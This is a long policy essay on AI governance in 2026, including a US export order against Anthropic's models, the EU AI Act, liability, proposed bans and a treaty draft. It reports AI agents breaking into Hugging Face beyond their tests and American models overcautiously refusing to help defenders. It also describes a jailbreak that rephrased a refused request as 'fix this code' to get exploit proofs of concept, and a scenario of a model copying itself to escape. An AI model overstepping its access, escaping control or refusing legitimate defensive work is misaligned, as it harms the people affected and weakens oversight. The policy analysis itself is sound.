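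A White House official denied that the government had approved the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and citing a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. But companies may reasonably doubt that they are free to refuse. OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the order against Anthropic. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

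### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Sacks gave the administration's side in a June 13 post, which Tom's Hardware reported in detail in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A day later, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had already published its own side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

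| Question | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | Mythos's hacking abilities, enough for the "operability of a cyber weapon" | A few minor software flaws that people already knew about |
| Could other public models do the same? | It published no comparison | Yes, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| What happened before the order? | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable | The government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak |
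| Why act against Anthropic? | For safety, and not because of its earlier disputes with the government | Through a "misunderstanding"; the same standard would stop nearly all new models |

The most detailed outside account of Amazon's findings comes from Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report, Fortune (2026) wrote, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described what the researchers did:

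1. They took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws.
2. They asked Fable to review the code for security issues, and it refused.
3. They asked it to "fix this code" instead, and it did.
4. In several manual steps, they turned the results into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

To test a repair, a programmer may have to write a script that attacks the flaw and check that the attack fails. The same script can work against a computer whose owner has not installed the repair. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centered on such "proofs of concept", which security teams also use in their ordinary work (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The output that Sacks saw as a weapon may therefore be the same output that Moussouris saw as a test.

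Anthropic's account changed slightly. On June 12 the company mentioned only that Fable had identified flaws, but on June 30 it acknowledged that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and the government has published nothing that contradicts the result.

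The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that this jailbreak added little. But a flaw in Fable's filters does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos, which only selected partners could use. Tom's Hardware relayed a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would fit one of Lutnick's legal grounds, which concerns foreign military intelligence. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If officials had evidence of such access, they withheld their strongest justification from the company best placed to investigate it.

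The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could fix the flaw. Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model worse at defensive work. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, so the fix Sacks had asked for was possible. But the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, which is the drawback Moussouris had predicted.

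### What the government did not explain

No one has published Amazon's report, the government's assessment of the risk, the standard the government applied or the list of organizations that got Mythos back first. Lutnick's letter was also secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions in a U.S. House of Representatives letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether models still on sale had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

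Kessler answered a few such questions at the July 14 hearing on his bureau's budget. His prepared statement, Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, covered fines, tariffs and Chinese software in cars but did not mention the order. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

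When Jayapal pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". They may have reached that view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness. Without the assessment, nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISI's findings supported the shutdown.

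Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler also called the order a step toward objective standards for the whole government. Asked whether there would be public rules for the industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen." The government had therefore recalled a product before it had a public standard for such recalls. On August 3, five U.S. senators were still asking what the standard was, who applied it and how a company could appeal, though they accepted that the security concern might have been real (U.S. Senate, 2026).

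### Is using a model an export?

Export control law lets the government require a license before sensitive goods, software or technical information go abroad. The law can also treat sharing such information with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. For example, if an American company shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian engineer in Boston, this can count as a "deemed export" to Brazil.

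The Bureau of Industry and Security can make rules for a whole industry or send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that the Commerce Department uses these letters fairly regularly, for example to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The article described the tool as familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic letter as unprecedented, because it applied to foreigners everywhere. It urged the department to say publicly what the threat was, how Anthropic could remove it and whether other models had the same problem.

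The legal difficulty is that a person in Canada who uses Fable never receives the model. The weights stay on a server, and only text travels back and forth. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separated three things that the government might be trying to control, in an article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security:

- **The weights.** Export law fits these best, but ordinary users never get them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the flaw.
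- **The answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technical information. But this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Fable's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.
- **Access.** Export controls have not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not go that far.

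Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, called the authority "plausible" and the facts "murky". The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, whose author had seen the letter, was more skeptical. Lutnick had restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular answers, so the argument about answers did not help him much. The bureau had also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone does not count as receiving it.

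The government's best reply is that a rival could send Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay compared this to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. If such laborious copying does not make a program an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model one.

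Lutnick's choice of legal grounds weakened his case. He relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for applying that rule to every foreigner. The law firm also cited three opinions from the bureau, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 and still on its website, under which remote use of software is not an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also noted the oddity that the restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models, although foreigners can download complete copies of them.

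The objections look stronger than the defense, but no court has ruled on them. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge on June 23 to cancel the order. The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore use the same theory again, and if it lifts each restriction within a few weeks, judges may never rule on it.

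### What the order achieved and what it cost

The order took effect quickly. Within hours of a letter on a Friday evening, no customer anywhere could use either model. It also gave the government bargaining power. Anthropic improved its filter, set up a team to watch for reported jailbreaks around the clock, and promised officials more access to future models before release, though it had already been giving them some.

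It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. The other models that could do what Amazon had demonstrated remained available throughout. The order as written also didn't bar American criminals from using Fable, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American.

The shutdown also hurt defenders. For two weeks or more, Mythos's approved users went without their best tool for finding flaws in their own software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order that weekend, the Miami Herald reported. Some of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos when the government lifted the controls.

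Excessive caution in American models can also hurt defenders. The five senators wrote that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

That break-in also showed that the government's controls on customer access did not cover developers' internal use of their models. Officials had spent two weeks deciding which customers could have GPT-5.6, but the worst incident of the summer started in OpenAI's own tests, mostly with a research model that it never planned to sell. Lutnick's order likewise did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using Fable and Mythos in their research.

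### A better procedure on the same facts

The questions from Congress, together with Anthropic's complaints, suggest what the government could have done differently in June:

1. **Set a standard beforehand.** Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack and how easy they are to discover. On the public evidence, Amazon's would score very low on the first measure but high on the last, since it relied on three ordinary words. Officials should not simply adopt a scale written by the company they are judging. But with some published scale, they could have explained why they recalled Fable and left GPT-5.5 alone.
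2. **Compare the model with others.** CAISI could have tried Amazon's technique on other public models. On the night of the order, Anthropic could already report that some of them found the same flaws.
3. **Show the company the evidence.** Officials could have given Anthropic a written account, classified if necessary, and a day or two to answer it or fix the problem.
4. **Choose the narrowest measure that works.** They could have suspended Fable and left Mythos with its approved defenders. Lutnick's decision of June 26 came close to this, two weeks late.
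5. **Give reasons, an end date and an appeal.** This would also have helped the administration against the suspicion that it was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, which Sacks denied.

An official who believes that a cyber weapon is loose may reply that there is no time for any of this. Discussion gives attackers more time, and publishing the evidence could teach them the technique. According to Sacks, the government first asked Anthropic to act, and Anthropic refused. A needless delay could also do more harm than a needless shutdown, because it could allow a serious attack, whereas a shutdown would interrupt service for some days.

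This is a good argument for acting before a hearing, but not for skipping the hearing altogether. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless a judge extends it for a good reason. A longer-lasting injunction requires giving the other side notice and a chance to respond. Lutnick could have suspended Fable on Friday and shown Anthropic the evidence on Saturday. The suspension could then have ended after a week unless someone outside his department renewed it. The standard would not have delayed the suspension, since officials would have written it before the emergency.

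The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the government either. It can keep a jailbreak secret and still publish the test that a jailbreak has to meet. The House members offered to hear the evidence in a classified meeting, and the senators invited the government to provide a classified annex.

Attackers could no longer use the jailbreak once Anthropic had switched off the models, so the emergency cannot explain why officials published no reasons for 18 days. A sound procedure might well have let Lutnick take Fable offline on June 12. But it is hard to see how officials could have justified keeping it offline until July, unless they had evidence that they have still not disclosed.

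## What national governments can and should decide

Most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm never agreed to the risk. A customer who distrusts Anthropic can cancel a subscription, but cancelling won't protect the customer's town if someone else uses a model to attack the power grid. Democracies usually handle such risks by law, which gives the people exposed to them a say through their votes. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as saying that leaving safety to companies' voluntary promises "is not how this works in any other industry".

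A government can also bind every company in its territory. Suppose five companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a combined chance of about 9.6 percent. If four of them voluntarily cut their own risk to 0.2 percent, the combined chance falls to 2.8 percent, and the fifth company accounts for most of what remains. A law that held all five to 0.2 percent would reduce the total to 1 percent. Amodei likewise wrote in his November essay that a single company's defection could endanger the public even if most of its rivals operated safely, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

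This is a strong argument for letting some public authority overrule the companies. It leaves open what that authority should be able to stop and whether existing governments would use the power well.

### What governments can already stop

| Form of control | What triggers it | Who decides | What it can stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in California's SB 53 | Training a model with a set amount of computing power | The developer | Nothing | In force |
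| Testing under the US order of June 2 | A developer volunteers a model that is good at hacking | The developer, after officials test the model | Nothing | In force, with secret rules |
| The EU AI Act, Article 93 | A breach of the rules or a serious risk | The European Commission | Sale or use in the EU | In force |
| Licensing before release | A developer wants to release a model | A regulator | Release, and training if the law covers it | No such US law |
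| Liability | Harm, or illegal conduct | Courts | Usually nothing until after the harm | In force, with a major case pending |
| Ban | A model has a forbidden trait | Lawmakers, then prosecutors | Development, possession and use | Proposed in Congress |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Under the law, a single incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than a million deaths.

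California can fine a company that breaks these rules but can't stop it from training or releasing a model. The reporting rules also have a gap. Developers must report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in on that ground.

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers only unreleased models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers may then give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create compulsory licensing, but the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that it sets up a substantial process for reviewing models before release. A future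 Congress could make that process compulsory instead of having to design a new one.

The public can't judge how well this testing works. Officials finished the detailed framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

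The European Union's powers are much stronger. The EU acts much like a national government, since its AI Act binds all 27 member countries. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

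The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It may hold a formal dialogue with the company first, and the company can challenge a fine in court. Anthropic had no comparable process when it received the US order in June.

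However, the EU controls only its own market. It could make OpenAI withdraw a model from Europe, but people elsewhere could still use it, including to attack European targets. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale, so Article 93 would have been little help against the July break-in.

No American law requires a license to release a frontier model. China comes closer, because companies there generally have to pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the public, though much of that process concerns political content. S. 2938, a 2025 US Senate bill, would set up a federal testing program and require a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The text on congress.wiki lists "potential nationalization" among the options the program would develop.

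### Lawsuits and consumer protection

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

An advantage of liability is that lawmakers don't have to predict how AI will go wrong. Companies, which know the most about their own models, have to work out what precautions are reasonable. If something goes wrong, both sides present evidence to a judge, mostly in public.

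Liability works best for harm that is serious but that a company could pay for, such as an outage costing $2 billion. The July break-in did little damage, so compensation alone would give OpenAI only a weak incentive to prevent a much worse attack. After a true catastrophe, the damages could be many times what the company is worth. A court could partly address these problems by ordering OpenAI to change how it tests models, or by imposing penalties larger than the damage.

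Amodei wants liability to continue alongside new regulation and doesn't think obeying an AI law should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. If compliance did protect companies, they would have little reason to address dangers the regulator had missed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using another existing power, its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The inquiry reportedly covers safety incidents and safeguards.

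This power is better suited to cases where a company has misled customers about its safeguards than to catastrophic risk, because a company can be honest about a model that is too dangerous to build. The inquiry could still give officials internal evidence that SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose.

### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes, whose designs the Federal Aviation Administration must approve. He proposed mandatory testing for models above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency would run the tests, or the government would authorize and inspect private organizations to run them. The government could then block or reverse a release based on the results.

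He wanted to confine this power to the four risks and add protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Requiring evidence from someone other than the deciding official would be a real protection, because a judge could compare the official's reasons with the test results. The limit to four risks protects less than it seems to, because automated AI research is part of the daily work of every frontier company, and a hostile official could nearly always find something to object to.

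By November Amodei wanted considerably more. Stanton described his five principles for federal legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and use as well as releases, through a well-defined process.
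3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, such as the waiting period he has proposed for using new models in AI research, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The most important change would let the government act on models that a company uses only internally. Amodei's June proposal was mainly about releases, so it would have done little about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

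The fifth principle is the least developed. To enforce a limit on the pace of AI, a regulator needs a reliable way to measure that pace. METR's estimates of Anthropic's rate of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the analysis. If the law had set a limit of 1.5 times, Anthropic could have cited a credible analysis showing that it complied, and its regulator could have cited another showing that it didn't. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would be easier to enforce but less closely tied to the danger.

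Amodei has good reason to worry about rigid rules. In June he wrote that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, items that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. A company can revise its policy in weeks, but Congress may take years to amend a law. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by naming the four risks in the law and leaving the tests to an agency. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) also recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless lawmakers renew it.

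Amodei opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further in most areas. In 2025, he fought an attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Companies would rather obey one law than fifty. But under a single federal law, one weak compromise or one hostile administration leaves the whole country exposed, so state laws are a useful backup for now.

Amodei's proposals "met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to the summary of Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Anthropic could afford to comply with them more easily than a small rival could.

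### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar proposed much harsher measures in September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one to the public.

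Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. This standard is much lower than requiring AI to be far beyond human ability, and some people would argue that the best models of December 2026 already meet it.

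The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, meaning characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The list includes the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that existing systems already have such traits. The sponsors themselves stated in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A student who downloaded an open-weight model that could deceive people might therefore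 possess a banned system.

Sanders and Casar could answer that current models are dangerous and the law should cover them, but Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Either he means to exempt many models with these traits or the text is broader than he intends. A law that nearly every AI company breaks lets prosecutors choose which companies to punish. Lawmakers could fix much of this by setting a minimum level for each trait and naming the test that measures it.

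Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Amodei's fourth principle has the same target, and so does Narayanan's suggestion that regulators focus on fully automated self-improvement. Restricting self-improvement is one of the few measures that people with very different views of the danger could accept.

The larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement once but never defines it, so the narrower bill would need its own definition. It could forbid companies from letting AI design, run and approve changes to a frontier model unless a named employee has reviewed the changes. Inspectors could check for that review, although a hurried employee might approve whatever the AI proposed. A ban on every use of AI in AI research would be simpler, but it would outlaw the way all the leading companies now work.

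### The case against state control

A government can know too little to use its powers well. Amodei acknowledged in June that regulators often lack the information they need to make difficult economic trade-offs. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could not estimate the company's pace of progress precisely. Few agencies have staff as skilled as METR's, and AI companies can hire those staff away for much higher pay. Licensed private testers would help, but many of them also hope to work for the companies one day.

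Companies can also shape the rules that bind them. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An early draft asked for access to models up to 90 days before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and the final order asked for no more than 30. This sequence is what one would expect if the calls caused the change, though they may not have.

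Large companies can benefit from strict rules too. Frazier argued that high compliance costs favor established companies over new ones. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the extra burden. Lawmakers can reduce large companies' advantage by paying for small companies' tests, but they can't remove it entirely, because a frontier developer with few staff can be as dangerous as a large one and so needs strict rules too.

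The government also wants powerful AI for itself. The National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign computers, helps run the voluntary testing program, and a top official there wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If the agency discovers that a model is excellent at hacking, it has reasons both to warn the public and to keep the ability to itself. It previously kept quiet for years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows, until someone stole its tool for exploiting it. Attackers then used the tool in the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

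Because the testing framework is secret, such conflicts are harder to detect. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, criticized the framework, and several federal agencies now face a lawsuit that raised concerns about corruption, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). An allegation is weak evidence of corruption, but publishing the rules would make a false one much easier to disprove.

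### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company until February 27 to agree and threatened to use a law that can compel companies to supply goods for national defense.

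Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The designation would have kept military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

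The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected leaders, not a contractor, should decide how the country defends itself. If it disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought from someone else. But the supply-chain label would have damaged Anthropic's business with other companies. The label was also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's earlier threat, because he was treating Claude as both a security risk and something the military could not do without.

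Officials in this dispute wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, and they were not acting on a concern that Claude might cause a catastrophe. If they had also had the power to block its models for safety reasons, they could have threatened to use it unless the company gave way. The dispute is therefore a strong argument against letting the officials who buy AI for the military also decide which models are safe to release, but a much weaker one against a separate safety agency that has to publish its criteria, rely on outside tests and defend its decisions in court.

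Amodei wrote in June that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He also suggested banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and closing the loophole that lets officials buy Americans' data in bulk for surveillance. People who want the state to control AI because AI is dangerous have good reason to support such limits, since a government that had the only powerful models could be dangerous too.

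### Washington's changing position

Trump's statements about AI shifted repeatedly in autumn 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The next week he told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. By the end of the month he was promoting the six companies' voluntary accord. On October 4 he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

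In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

His tone changed more than his policy. Throughout the autumn he accepted voluntary promises and rejected strict binding rules. The June order against Anthropic came only ten days after he had signed an order disclaiming compulsory licensing, and it showed that his administration would still use compulsion when it chose to. This leaves companies unsure what the government will demand and the public unsure whether it will act when it should. A law would reduce both problems because it would not change with his mood.

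Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has called AI "a top priority". The Sanders-Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that Trump's administration would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate on AI safety. If Cohen is right, the main legal checks on American AI companies for the next two years will come from states, courts and the EU.

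### Preparing while the risk is disputed

Governments can prepare for a catastrophe without first settling how likely it is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that officials usually try to predict the most serious risks and prepare for those. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread a disease the way they spread Covid-19.

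Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with what a government would need to be able to do:

1. Planners write varied scenarios for four threats: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. For each threat, they cover all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm.
2. They list possible government capabilities as an action and a target, such as containing a model or containing the computing power it runs on.
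3. They judge whether each capability would apply in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects.
4. They choose a rule for setting priorities. One rule favors capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another favors those that matter most in the worst cases.

In a small trial that compared 13 capabilities, mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32 percent, the most of any capability. Existing institutions also seemed better prepared for biological attacks and cyberattacks than for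 loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so lacking any one of them could defeat the whole response.

These results are only illustrations. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, covered 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and rated each at most twice. The method also relies on prediction more than it seems to. When planners count every scenario equally, they give a far-fetched one as much weight as a likely one, and someone still has to decide which scenarios to include.

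Even so, the method gives officials questions that they can answer now. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers tonight, who would notice? Which agency would take charge, and could it legally order the cloud company to shut the computers down? In July, OpenAI took more than a week to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and a government that relied on the company for warning would have lost at least that much time. Officials could rehearse such an event with AI and cloud companies for far less than a pause would cost, and the exercise would be useful whether a runaway model or a human hacker caused the next emergency.

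A rehearsal would probably show that officials need new legal powers, such as the power to shut down part of a data center within an hour. The Pentagon dispute is a reason to write limits on those powers at the same time. A law could require the agency to specify which computers to shut down and, as with a recall, to justify the shutdown promptly to someone outside the agency or let it lapse.

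## Whether the decision belongs to international bodies

A law that binds every AI company in the United States does not restrict companies abroad. If American law removed all danger from American developers, but developers elsewhere together had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a global catastrophe, Americans would still face a risk of nearly 10 percent over ten years.

Most of the people exposed to that risk also have no say in it. About four in five people live outside the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. They can't vote in American elections, and even Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out.

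The argument for an international decision is that it would cover developers across countries and give the people affected a say. An agreement could do one without the other. For example, a deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers but give the rest of the world no vote.

### Which threats need an international answer

The argument applies best to an AI system that nobody can stop, because such a system would endanger every country, even those that had been careful with their own developers.

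An engineered disease would also cross borders, but countries could cooperate against it without an AI treaty, for example by all agreeing to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The case for international decision-making is weaker for cyberattacks, because a country can repair its own software and defend its own power grid. International help is still useful, especially against attackers who use open-weight models, since criminals anywhere can use a model released in one country. Harm that stays within one company or country doesn't require a treaty.

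### How a halt would work

Lifland has named two examples of the deal he wants with China. One is a draft treaty that four MIRI researchers, including Barnett, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

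Their treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades:

1. **Limit training.** Countries would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.
2. **Find the chips.** Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared clusters using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Officials would also track new chips from the few factories that make them.
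3. **Check how people use them.** Inspectors would confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. At first they would need constant physical access, though tamper-resistant features built into chips might later do some of the work.
4. **Restrict research.** Countries would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and would interview researchers to check. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.
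5. **Investigate suspicions.** A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could then order an inspection, and the country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
6. **Punish breaches.** The council could demand closer monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb the facilities.

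The limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Scher and colleagues set it below the leading models of 2025 because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. The 16-chip rule supports this limit, since 16 H100s running constantly at full speed would take about two years to reach it.

The restriction on research exists because better methods would undermine the limit. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after five years a legal training run could achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today.

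The treaty would do little about present-day misuse. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, many of them open-weight. The treaty would forbid large modifications to these models but not their use, so criminals would keep the tools they have now.

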